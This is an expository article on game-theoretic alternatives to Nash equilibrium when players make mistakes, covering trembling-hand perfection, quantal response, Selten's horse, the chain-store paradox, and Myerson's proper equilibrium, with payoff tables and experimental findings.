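# Equilibrium in Games When Players Make Mistakes: Trembling-Hand Perfection, Quantal Response and Other Alternatives to Nash Equilibrium

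## Nash equilibrium and four kinds of mistake it leaves out

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Wage bargaining, auctions and poker are all games in this sense. Game theorists usually predict how a game will go by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching alone. The American mathematician John Nash introduced the idea in 1950, and economists, political scientists and biologists have relied on it since.

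Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone else does exactly as expected. Real players slip, choose carelessly, misjudge one another and sometimes act for reasons nobody foresaw. In the 1960s Reinhard Selten, a German economist, began to reject some Nash equilibria as unreasonable, and in 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey replaced players who always choose the best option with players whose choices are noisy. Others dropped the assumption that players judge each other correctly, or looked for strategies that hold up against an opponent who might do anything. All these alternatives start from the same few definitions.

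### Strategies, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A pure strategy is a definite plan of action. A mixed strategy gives each pure strategy a probability, and its expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A payoff measures everything a player cares about in an outcome, but experimenters pay players in money and hope that the amounts match their payoffs.

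In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version below, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 7, 7 | 0, 12 |
| **Defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose the column player cooperates with probability p. The row player then expects 7p from cooperating and 12p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 8p, from defecting, so defecting is better by 4 + p, which is at least 4 points. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff given what the others do, so defection is the best response to any strategy the column player chooses. Cooperation is a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy has a higher expected payoff whatever the others do. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect and get 4 each, although each would get 7 if both cooperated.

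Few games can be solved by dominance. One that cannot is the stag hunt, the opening example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. Two hunters who have lost sight of each other must each choose between continuing to hunt a deer, which takes both of them to catch, and settling for a hare.

| | Deer | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Deer** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Hare** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Deer is the best response if the other hunter goes for deer with probability above one half, and hare is best below that. So there are two equilibria in pure strategies, one where both hunt deer and one where both hunt hare. In a third equilibrium, each hunter picks deer half the time. Both choices then earn 1 on average, so neither hunter has a reason to change. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) shows that the same indifference holds in every mixed equilibrium, because players give positive probability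 only to pure strategies that are best responses to the other players' strategies.

Game theorists call an equilibrium strict if any player who switches alone ends up worse off. The equilibria where both hunt deer or both hunt hare are strict, since a hunter who switches alone loses a point. The fifty-fifty equilibrium is weak, because a hunter who switches alone has the same expected payoff.

Nash also proved that every finite game, one with finitely many players and pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium. The proof uses a rule that adjusts any profile, meaning a list of one strategy per player. For each player, the rule adds weight to every pure strategy that would earn more than the player's current mix, in proportion to the gain, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Because the adjusted profile depends continuously on the original, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees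 that the rule leaves at least one profile unchanged. Nobody can gain by switching from that profile. Every player uses at least one pure strategy that earns no more than the mix as a whole, and if any other strategy earned more, the rescaling would have reduced the weight on the first.

### Payoff tables and game trees

A payoff table suits games in which players choose without seeing each other's choices. A game tree also shows the order of moves and what each player knows when making a decision. It starts at a single point, branches at each decision and ends in payoffs. An information set is a group of decision points that the player about to move cannot tell apart.

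The prisoner's dilemma can take this form too. The row player moves first, and the column player then chooses without seeing that move. The column player could be at either of two points, one following cooperation and one following defection, but both belong to one information set, so there is a single decision to make. If the column player could see the move, there would be two information sets, and a strategy would have to name an action at each. The column player would then have four pure strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the row player, or do the opposite.

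Listing plans in this way turns any tree into a table, and Nash's definition then applies to it. But the conversion loses the distinction between a plan for a point that play never reaches and a plan the player will have to carry out.

### Strangers who cooperate

Two researchers at RAND, a research organisation in California, devised the payoffs for a prisoner's dilemma on the day they heard about Nash's theorem, according to Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. They had one pair of players repeat the game more than a hundred times, and the players did not always defect. Nash later objected that a theory of a single game might not apply to repeated play. The objection is fair, since someone who will meet the same partner again can reward cooperation and punish defection.

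Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed that difficulty in one of their treatments. Subjects played 200 separate games with the payoffs 7, 0, 12 and 4, and were randomly rematched for each game. Goeree and colleagues report that roughly 10 to 20% of choices were cooperative, apart from the first and last periods. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, put the share at under 30% in the last ten rounds.

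These choices may not have been mistakes. Andreoni and Miller thought they weren't, because cooperation did not decline over the 200 rounds, whereas one would expect people to learn to avoid errors. They concluded that the population contained many "altruistic types". If so, those subjects were not playing the game in the table above, because their real payoffs included the stranger's winnings. Their altruism would have to be strong, because when 15% of strangers cooperate, cooperating is the best choice only for someone who values a stranger's point at more than half a point of their own.

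Noise accounts for the same data about as well. Goeree and colleagues point out that a model of noisy choice can fit any cooperation rate below one half in this game, so the game is a poor test of the model. The cooperation rate also varies between experiments. In a 1996 experiment by Cooper and colleagues, where cooperating cost between 2 and 3.5 points instead of 4 to 5, the rate was 20 to 25% in the later rounds. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, found rates close to zero in their one-shot sessions. The safest conclusion is that some people in some laboratories persistently choose a dominated strategy, and that we cannot tell why from the prisoner's dilemma alone.

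### What has to hold for Nash play

Players reach a Nash equilibrium when each maximises expected payoff and has correct beliefs about what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma the first condition is enough, because defecting is best whatever a player believes. Cooperation in experiments is therefore hard for the theory to explain, since wrong beliefs cannot account for it. Either the subjects did not maximise their expected payoffs, or the experimenters misjudged what those payoffs were.

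In the stag hunt, two rational hunters can fail to coordinate if one expects the other to hunt deer and the other expects the first to hunt hare. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players will reach a pure-strategy equilibrium if they are rational and know what the others will choose, but it calls this knowledge "an implausibly strong requirement". Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave conditions for mixed strategies in 1995, which Brandl and Brandt (2023) summarise in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*. If two players know each other's beliefs and know each other to be rational, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. With more than two players, the beliefs must also be common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on) and derive from the same prior beliefs.

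Nash also gave a less demanding interpretation of equilibrium, which he called the "mass-action" interpretation. In a passage of his 1950 thesis, reprinted in *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, he imagined a large population for each role in the game, with players drawn at random to meet. The players don't need to understand the game or reason about each other. They only need to notice which strategies have done well and gradually move towards them. When the frequencies of the strategies stop changing, they form an equilibrium.

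Nothing guarantees that the drift will stop. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who update their beliefs sensibly in an endlessly repeated game come arbitrarily close to Nash play, even if they know only their own payoffs. But in 1964 Lloyd Shapley had found games in which a natural process of adjustment never settles. Male side-blotched lizards also show this pattern. They come in three types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, and the types' shares of the population keep cycling.

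### Allowing for small losses

The simplest way to relax Nash's definition is to let players do slightly worse than their best response. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a fixed amount, ε, by changing strategy alone. When ε is zero, the definition is the same as Nash's.

In the same prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates 15% of the time against an opponent who does the same gives up an average of 0.15 × 4.15, or about 0.62, points a game. If ε is 0.7, this pair is in ε-equilibrium. So are a pair who never cooperate, a pair who each cooperate 5% of the time, and a pair in which one player cooperates 17% of the time and the other never does. The definition only limits each player's average loss. It doesn't specify how likely any particular mistake is, and it treats frequent small mistakes the same as rare large ones if the average loss stays within the limit. It also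 provides no way to choose ε.

ε-equilibrium is more useful for explaining why people don't switch to an action that would earn them slightly more. Friedman and Oprea let subjects switch between cooperation and defection at any moment during a 60-second period, with payoffs accumulating throughout. In most of their games, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When a partner can respond almost instantly, the player who defects first has an advantage only briefly. A player who keeps cooperating therefore gives up very little, and ε-equilibrium allows it.

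### Four ways to model a mistake

To say more than that small losses are possible, we need a theory of where errors come from. The main theories differ in which of Nash's two conditions they drop.

One approach keeps both and uses mistakes only as a test. Suppose each player has a tiny probability of making a slip, which game theorists call a tremble, and let that probability shrink to zero. Some Nash equilibria fail this test however small the trembles are. In an example from Nash's own paper, two players each choose a or b, and both get 1 if both choose a and 0 otherwise. Both choosing b is an equilibrium, since neither player can gain by switching alone. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose a, a is strictly better. Nash called this equilibrium "an example of instability" but did not pursue the point. A rule that excludes such equilibria is called a refinement.

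Brandl and Brandt prove that Nash equilibrium is the only solution concept that always gives an answer and meets three mild requirements. A strategy that beats all the player's others must have some chance of being played. Adding an exact duplicate of a strategy must make no real difference. And if players would behave in a certain way in each of two games, they must be able to behave that way when a coin toss decides between the two after they have chosen. Any refinement of Nash equilibrium therefore fails at least one of these conditions. Refinements based on vanishing mistakes also don't explain why Andreoni and Miller's subjects played a dominated strategy, because the predicted chance of playing one falls to zero as the mistakes vanish.

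A model in which mistakes persist must drop the first condition of Nash equilibrium, that each player chooses a best response. In models of quantal response, players choose better strategies more often but never choose the best one with certainty, so an error that loses 5 points is rarer than one that loses 1. Beliefs remain correct, and each player allows for the noise in everyone else's choices. Errors are therefore predictable, and they can have large effects because one player's errors change how well the other players' strategies do.

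Players can also choose the best action given mistaken beliefs about what their opponents will do. A hunter who thinks a partner has a 30% chance of going after deer, when the true chance is 90%, will hunt hare instead. Models of mistaken beliefs are good at explaining odd behaviour in games where the best choice depends heavily on what others will do. They cannot explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating is worse than defecting whatever a player believes.

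Finally, a theorist can choose not to model the error at all. A player might be confused, malicious or malfunctioning, or might have aims that are not in the payoff table. The theorist then works out what the other players can guarantee themselves regardless of what that player does. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes for hare gets 1 whatever the partner does.

### Four meanings of "stable"

People who call an equilibrium stable may mean different things. In the weakest sense, which is Nash's definition, no player gains by deviating alone. In a stronger sense, each player's strategy must also remain optimal under at least some pattern of small mistakes. Strict equilibria, in which any player who deviates alone does worse, always meet this condition because small enough mistakes by others can't outweigh that loss.

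When biologists and researchers who study learning call an equilibrium stable, they usually mean that play returns to it over time after something pushes it away. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. Computer scientists who design systems that must work despite faulty parts are concerned instead with whether players who stick to their strategies suffer when someone else deviates. An equilibrium is immune to a deviation if those players are not harmed by it.

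The two small games above are enough to pull these meanings apart.

| Equilibrium | Nobody gains by deviating | Survives small perturbations | Play returns over time | Others unharmed by a deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's example, both choose b | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Stag hunt, each picks deer half the time | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Stag hunt, both pick deer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt, both pick hare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

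The fifty-fifty equilibrium of the stag hunt survives some patterns of slips, but a population that starts with 51% deer hunters drifts until everyone hunts deer, and with 49% it drifts until everyone hunts hare. Other mixed equilibria are stable. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* analyzes Hawk and Dove, a game in which aggressive animals do well among peaceful ones and badly among their own kind. A population playing this game returns to an even mixture from any mixed starting point, although the equilibrium is not strict.

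The bottom two rows are the disputed ones. A pair of deer hunters earns twice what a pair of hare hunters does, and neither partner has a reason to switch to hares. But if one deer hunter makes a mistake, the other earns nothing, while a hare hunter earns the same whatever the partner does.

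## The entry game: vanishing mistakes and trembling-hand perfection

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. In one example, a market has one established firm, the incumbent, and one possible entrant. If the entrant stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can fight, which gives both 0, or yield, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. In *Strategic equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) uses these payoffs to explain an objection Selten raised in 1965.

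| | Fight | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent yields. In another, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. Entering there would give the entrant 0 instead of 1, and the incumbent gets 3 whatever it plans, because it never has to act. Even a plan to fight two times in three keeps the entrant out, since entering then earns no more than 1 on average.

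If the entrant entered, the incumbent would earn 0 by fighting and 1 by yielding, so it would yield. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability ε. Fighting then earns the incumbent 3(1 − ε), and yielding earns 3(1 − ε) + ε. Yielding is better by ε, so the plan to fight is no longer a best response, however small ε is. The equilibrium with entry survives small enough mistakes because it is strict.

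### Subgame perfection and Selten's horse

Selten's first remedy was subgame perfect equilibrium, which does not involve mistakes. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single decision point, includes everything after it and does not cut through any information set. The incumbent's decision is a one-player subgame in which the only equilibrium choice is to yield, so the equilibrium based on the threat is not subgame perfect.

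When players can see all earlier moves, backward induction finds the subgame perfect equilibria. You solve the last decisions first, replace each with the payoffs it leads to, and work back to the start. This gives exactly one equilibrium unless some payoffs are tied. Ernst Zermelo was using this procedure in 1912.

Hidden moves cause trouble, as Selten showed with a three-player game that game theorists now call Selten's horse. Player 1 can go down, which hands the move to player 3, or across, which hands it to player 2. Player 2 can also go across, which ends the game, or down to player 3. Player 3 then chooses left or right without knowing who handed over the move. These are Selten's payoffs, as Sadanand and Tsakas give them in *Selten's Horse* (2023):

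| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Payoffs to 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across | Across | (no move) | 1, 1, 1 |
| Down | (no move) | Left | 3, 2, 2 |
| Down | (no move) | Right | 0, 0, 0 |
| Across | Down | Left | 4, 4, 0 |
| Across | Down | Right | 0, 0, 1 |

In *Taming selten's horse with impulse response*, Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025) describe two families of equilibria. In one, players 1 and 2 both go across, and player 3 plans to go left no more than a quarter of the time. In the other, player 1 goes down, player 3 goes left, and player 2 plans to go across at least a third of the time.

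The down-left equilibria depend on an unreasonable plan by player 2. If player 3 is going to go left, a player 2 who got the move would earn 4 by going down and only 1 by going across. Player 1, foreseeing this, would go across to get 4 instead of 3, and player 3 would then do better to go right. Subgame perfection does not rule out these equilibria. Player 3 can't tell whether player 2 has moved, so player 2's decision does not begin a subgame. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

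### The definition of 1975

Selten first called his subgame condition "perfectness". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he admitted that the word had been "premature" and used it instead for a stronger condition, which game theorists now call trembling-hand perfection.

The construction starts with a perturbed game, in which players sometimes lose control. At each information set h, the player slips with a small probability ε_h. Some psychological mechanism, which Selten left unexplained, then picks each available choice c with probability σ_h(c), and every choice has a positive chance. A player who intends to make choice c with probability s(c) therefore actually makes it with probability

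(1 − ε_h) s(c) + ε_h σ_h(c).

Each choice c at an information set h has probability at least ε_h σ_h(c), so play reaches each decision point with positive probability. Slips at different information sets are independent, and their probability doesn't depend on what the player meant to do. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intention at each information set is optimal given everyone's intentions and slips.

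A strategy profile is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the original game if some sequence of perturbed games, with slip probabilities shrinking to zero, has equilibria that approach that profile.

In any perturbed version of the entry game, the entrant enters with positive probability, so the incumbent means to yield. If the incumbent fights by mistake with probability δ, the entrant expects 3(1 − δ) from entering, which is more than the 1 it gets from staying out when δ is below two thirds. When mistakes are rare enough, every perturbed game therefore has the same equilibrium, in which the entrant means to enter and the incumbent means to yield.

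In the horse game, suppose players 1 and 2 both mean to go across but go down by mistake with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. Player 3 gets to move because of player 1's slip with probability ε₁ and because of player 2's slip with probability (1 − ε₁)ε₂. Player 3 earns 2 points by going left after player 1's slip and 1 point by going right after player 2's. So player 3 prefers right if player 2 slips a little more than twice as often as player 1. Some patterns of slips meet that condition, so the profile in which players 1 and 2 go across and player 3 plans to go right is perfect.

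If players 1 and 2 are equally likely to slip, player 3 would want to go left, and player 2 would then want to go down. In the equilibrium of the perturbed game, player 3 goes left a quarter of the time and player 2 sometimes deliberately goes down. Player 2's deliberate moves down vanish as the slips do, and the limit is another equilibrium of the same family. The down-left equilibria don't survive any pattern of slips, because any chance that player 1 goes across gives player 2 a reason to go down.

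An equilibrium is therefore trembling-hand perfect if it holds up under at least one pattern of mistakes, even an implausible one. Selten did not specify which mistakes are likely. Roger Myerson addressed this in 1978 with proper equilibrium, in which players are much less likely to make mistakes that lower their payoffs more.

Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did, has at least one perfect equilibrium. Each perturbed game has an equilibrium by a fixed-point argument like Nash's. Because the set of strategy profiles is closed and bounded, any infinite sequence of these equilibria in which the mistake probabilities shrink to zero has a subsequence that converges to a perfect equilibrium.

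A strategy is weakly dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better. In the entry game, yielding weakly dominates fighting. An equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is perfect exactly when neither player uses a weakly dominated strategy. With three or more players, this condition is necessary but not sufficient.

### Should players fear their own slips?

A game's payoff table and its game tree can have different perfect equilibria, because each represents mistakes differently. In an example from van Damme, player 1 can end the game at once, giving each player 2, or continue to the game below, where both players choose at the same time.

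| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

Any number above 1 would work in place of the 3 in the bottom right corner. Up is always better than down for player 1. So in the tree, player 2 expects up and goes left, and player 1 continues in order to get 3.

When the game is written as a single table, player 1 has three plans: stop, continue and go up, or continue and go down. A mistake now means choosing a whole plan by accident. If player 2 thinks the two mistaken plans are equally likely, going right earns player 2 an average of 1.5 after a mistake, and going left earns 1. Player 2 therefore plans to go right, and player 1 does better to stop. This is a perfect equilibrium of the table, but it isn't even subgame perfect in the tree. In the tree, player 1 goes down only after two separate mistakes, continuing and then choosing badly, so a player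 who has continued by mistake will almost certainly go up.

Selten concluded that the ordinary table was inadequate and replaced it with the agent normal form, a table with a separate player, called an agent, for every information set. Agents of the same player have the same payoffs, but each controls only one decision. The perfect equilibria of a tree are the perfect equilibria of its agent normal form.

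Splitting up players in this way makes them treat their own later decisions like those of somebody else, who might slip. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, describe a game in which player 1 can either keep a decision or hand it to player 2. Whoever decides chooses between a payoff of 1 for each player and 0 for each. Player 1 can guarantee 1 by keeping the decision and choosing well, and can't get more by handing it over. Yet handing it over is part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because player 1 may expect to slip more often than player 2.

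In 1984 van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players allow for the mistakes of others but not for their own later mistakes. Under this concept, Player 1 keeps the decision. The mathematician Jean-François Mertens thought it "far superior" to Selten's concept, and found games in which the two have no equilibrium in common.

Blume and Meier are less sure. In another of their examples, a single player can take 1 immediately or move on to a choice between 1 and 0. Moving on is quasi-perfect, although it gains nothing and adds the risk of slipping and getting 0. Their own version lets players take their own slips into account but makes these infinitely less likely than the slips of all the other players combined. Player 1 then keeps the decision in the first game, and the single player takes the 1 immediately in the second.

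### Beliefs in place of slips

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a nearly equivalent concept, sequential equilibrium, which specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. At each information set, the player assigns a probability to each decision point they might be at, and their strategy must be the best one given those probabilities and the other players' strategies. The probabilities must be the limit of those that players would get by updating with Bayes' rule if everyone made every choice with at least some small probability, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero.

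In Selten's horse, going right is a best response for player 3 if they believe there is at most a one-in-three chance that player 1 gave them the move. The equilibria in which player 1 goes down and player 3 goes left are not trembling-hand perfect, because player 2, who knows their position in the game, would be accepting a payoff of 1 when they could get 4.

Sequential equilibrium still derives beliefs from slips, but it requires a strategy to be optimal only once the slips have gone, so it is slightly weaker than perfection. In Nash's example of instability, both players choosing b is a sequential equilibrium, because b is as good as a when nobody slips, but it isn't perfect.

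These differences almost always disappear. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that for any given tree, the perfect and sequential equilibria are the same for almost all payoffs. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) extended the result to quasi-perfect equilibrium. "Almost all" means that if every possible list of payoffs is a point in space, the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. In Blume and Meier's first game, the concepts disagree only because keeping the decision and handing it over both pay exactly 1. If handing it over paid player 1 at most 0.99, all three concepts would have player 1 keep it, and if it paid 1.01, all three would have player 1 hand it over. Exact ties are common in games that people design, though, because different sequences of moves can often lead to the same prize.

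### Laboratory tests of the horse

Selten helped to design an experiment on his horse game but died before it was finished. Subjects kept the same role throughout, and in each period they chose how often to take each action in 100 automatic plays. In sessions of 50 periods with changing partners, Neugebauer and colleagues found that only 17% of plays ended with players 1 and 2 both going across, the outcome of the perfect equilibria. In 37% of plays, player 1 went down and player 3 went left, the outcome of the equilibria that Selten rejected. In longer sessions with fixed groups, the figures were 10% and 73%.

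Players often reached the outcome of the rejected equilibria, but they did not often follow the unreasonable plan behind them. Player 2's most frequent choice was always to go down, which is the best response when player 3 goes left, so Selten was right about player 2. The perfect equilibrium prediction failed mainly because player 3 kept going left. In each setting, player 3 chose a perfect equilibrium strategy less than 16% of the time, compared with about 26% for random choice.

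Experience didn't bring play closer to the perfect equilibrium. In the long sessions with changing partners, player 1 went across about half the time. If player 2 always goes down and player 3 always goes left, the three players then earn 3.5, 3 and 1 on average. Player 1 does better than in any equilibrium, and player 3 has no reason to change. Player 1 could get 4 by always going across, but player 3 would then earn nothing by going left and would switch to right. Neugebauer and colleagues think players learned to protect this arrangement.

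Sadanand and Tsakas found similar results with 96 subjects who took turns in all three roles and made one choice per round. They accidentally set player 2's payoff to 3 instead of 2 when player 1 goes down and player 3 goes left, but this does not change the equilibria. Player 2 mostly went down, player 3 mostly went left, and players 1 and 2 rarely both went across.

### The chain-store paradox

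Selten doubted that people would follow his reasoning in longer games. In 1978 he described a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. Each competitor knows what happened in earlier towns. In the 20-town version in Rosenthal (1981), *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, if a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the store gets 5. If the competitor enters, each side gets 2 when the store yields and 0 when it fights. The store wants to maximize its total payoff across all the towns.

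In the last town the store has no later competitor to deter, so it yields, and the competitor enters. Since fighting in town 19 can't change what happens in town 20, the store yields there too, and the same reasoning applies back to town 1. Every competitor enters, and the store earns 40. If fighting the first three competitors deterred the other 17, the store would earn 85. Selten found that even people who accepted the logic would not act on it. He took this as a sign that a theory of perfect rationality explains little of how people actually behave, and proposed a theory of limited rationality instead.

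Suppose the store has fought the first 14 competitors. By backward induction, competitor 15 should still expect it to yield. Trembling-hand perfection leads to the same prediction because it assumes that mistakes are independent. Competitor 15 must treat the fights as 14 separate accidents that reveal nothing about the store's next response. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern warned in 1944 that backward induction depends on a very strong assumption of persistent rationality.

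Rosenthal doubted that people make this assumption even once. Suppose you can either take x dollars now or let an anonymous, sensible stranger decide whether you both get nothing or you get a million dollars and they get one dollar. Most people Rosenthal asked would accept less than a million to avoid relying on the stranger. Rosenthal proposed that players assign probabilities to later moves, as they would to the weather. If competitors think the store is more likely to fight when fighting costs it less, their doubts build up from the last town backwards, and many of them stay out.

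Van Damme describes several other objections. Ken Binmore argued that people depart from perfect rationality in systematic ways, and that theorists should model how people think. Philip Reny argued that backward induction requires common knowledge that everyone is rational, which is impossible once a player has made a move that no rational player would make.

Robert Aumann replied in 1995 with a proof that common knowledge of rationality does imply backward induction in games where players see every earlier move. The proof shows that the assumption is consistent, and if the assumption holds, nobody deviates, so no evidence against it appears. But a store deciding whether to fight needs to know what competitors would think if it did, which is Reny's question. The theorem gives competitors no reason to keep believing the store is rational after 14 fights. Sergiu Hart's 1999 defence avoids the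 question by showing that evolution can lead a population to the backward induction outcome.

### A small chance of a different store

Kreps and Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox in 1982 by changing the game so that there was a tiny chance the store really did prefer to fight. An ordinary store can then profit from being mistaken for one that prefers to fight.

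With Rosenthal's payoffs, a competitor stays out if the chance of a fight is above one half. An ordinary store always yields in the last town, so the last competitor stays out only if there is at least an even chance that the store is a real fighter. In town 19, an ordinary store loses 2 by fighting, but if the fight keeps the last competitor out, it earns 5 in town 20 instead of 2. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that, after a fight, the last competitor thinks there is an even chance that the store is a real fighter. Half of the fights in town 19 then come from real fighters, so the chance of a fight is twice the chance that the store is one, and a one-in-four chance of a real fighter is enough to keep competitor 19 out.

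Each extra town halves the required chance that the store is a real fighter. With ten towns left, the required chance is 1 in 1,024, so if the actual chance is 1 in 1,000, the first 11 competitors stay out.

This explains the intuition that fighting early entrants should deter later ones, and it assumes that everyone is rational except one unlikely type of store. But the result depends on which type the theorist adds. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the store always yields, even when fighting would be more profitable, would keep nobody out.

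## Myerson's three-by-three game: which mistakes are likely, and why they happen

A convenient pattern of small mistakes can make an unreasonable equilibrium perfect. In 1978 the American economist Roger Myerson showed this by extending Nash's example of instability, in which two players choose a or b and both get 1 if both choose a, and 0 otherwise. Myerson added a strategy c that is bad for everyone. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, gives the payoffs:

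| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | −9, −9 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −7, −7 |
| **c** | −9, −9 | −7, −7 | −7, −7 |

Without c, the game is Nash's example, and only the equilibrium in which both players choose a is perfect. With c, the game has three Nash equilibria, in which both players choose a, both choose b or both choose c. The equilibrium at c is not perfect, because b is never worse than c and is usually better.

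But the equilibrium at b is now perfect. Suppose the other player means to choose b but slips to a with probability x and to c with probability y. Then a earns x − 9y and b earns −7y, so b is at least as good as a whenever y is at least half of x. If each slip has probability ε, a earns −8ε, b earns −7ε and c earns −7 − 2ε, so b is the best choice however small ε is.

Neither player intends to choose c in this equilibrium, so c matters only because someone might choose it by accident. That mistake would lower the player's payoff by about 7 points, while choosing a by accident would lower it by almost nothing.

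### Ranking mistakes by their cost

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, proposed that players make worse mistakes far less often. In an ε-perfect equilibrium, every strategy has some chance of being played, and any strategy that is not a best response has probability at most ε. An ε-proper equilibrium also requires that whenever one of a player's strategies earns less than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper equilibria as ε shrinks to zero.

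No ε-proper equilibria approach the equilibrium in which both players choose b. Against an opponent who nearly always chooses b, c earns about −7 and a earns about 0, so each player must choose c at most ε times as often as a. Once ε is below one half, players choose a by mistake more than twice as often as c, which makes a earn more than b. Each player must then choose b at most ε times as often as a, but near this equilibrium players choose b almost all the time. The only proper equilibrium is for both to choose a.

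Myerson proved that every finite game has a proper equilibrium and that proper equilibria are always perfect. In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens introduced a way to find proper equilibria by letting players choose only certain mixtures of strategies. With three strategies, the allowed mixtures are those with probabilities in the ratio 1 to ε to ε², in any order, for a small positive ε, and all averages of these. A player's best allowed mixture puts the largest probability on the best strategy and the smallest on the worst. Each restricted game has an equilibrium, and a limit of these equilibria as ε goes to zero is proper.

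Ranking mistakes also removes a conflict between trees and tables. In van Damme's example, stopping was a perfect equilibrium of the table but not of the tree, because in the table player 2 might think player 1 was as likely to go down by accident as up. But if player 2 goes right, going up earns player 1 a point and going down earns nothing. Ranking therefore makes an accidental down much rarer than an accidental up, so player 2 goes left and player 1 continues, as in the tree. Van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table always corresponds to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree, in which players ignore the possibility of their own later mistakes.

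### Do costly mistakes happen less often?

People usually take more care when more is at stake. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, call the ranking "a compelling behavioral axiom". In Myerson's game, a weak version of it is enough to reject the equilibrium at b. A mistake that loses 7 points need only be less than half as common as one that loses almost nothing.

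The definition requires much more than that. If one mistake loses 1 point and another loses 1.01, the ratio of the second's probability to the first's must fall to zero as ε does. Laboratory subjects make errors less often when the loss is larger, but nobody finds ratios that extreme. Some errors, such as misreading the instructions or pressing the wrong key, have nothing to do with payoffs. Someone who accidentally presses a neighbouring key may choose c more often than a because of where the keys are.

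Still, the ranking can give sensible advice. Suppose one player hides a penny heads up or tails up, and the other can either grab it or try to win it by guessing which side is up. The second player will grab it, so the first loses the penny however it lies. The first player can choose heads with any probability in a perfect equilibrium, but only with probability one half in a proper one. If heads were more likely, a second player who guessed by mistake would nearly always guess heads, so the first would do better with tails.

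Properness has a stranger weakness, which was one of Kohlberg and Mertens's concerns. Adding an option equivalent to something a player could already do can change which equilibria are proper. In the game below, player 1 can stop, which gives both players 2, or try to coordinate with player 2.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

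Player 1 stopping and player 2 going right is a proper equilibrium. When player 2 goes right, player 1 would earn 1 from down and 0 from up, so player 1 is much more likely to play down by mistake than up. That makes right player 2's best choice.

Suppose the game gains a row for a plan to stop three times in four and go up otherwise. This gives player 1 no new ability, since player 1 could already follow the plan by tossing two coins. Against right, the new row earns 1.5, which is more than down earns, so player 1 is much more likely to choose it by accident than to choose down. Because the new row leads up a quarter of the time, player 2 should expect up to be a more common accident than down, and go left. Player 1 then prefers to go up and get 3, so stopping is no longer part of any proper equilibrium.

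Kohlberg and Mertens wanted a solution that such additions would not affect, and proposed strategic stability. A set of equilibria is stable if, for every pattern of small mistakes, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to some member of the set, and no smaller set has this property. In Myerson's game the equilibrium at a is stable by itself because it is strict. The equilibrium at b is not, because players do better with a than with b whenever accidental a's are more than twice as common as accidental c's.

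The definition uses sets because a single equilibrium may not withstand every pattern of mistakes. In the penny game, the hider should choose tails if most mistaken guesses are heads, and heads if most are tails. The stable set therefore contains two equilibria, one with the penny always heads up and one with it always tails up. It does not include the fifty-fifty mixture, which is the only proper equilibrium.

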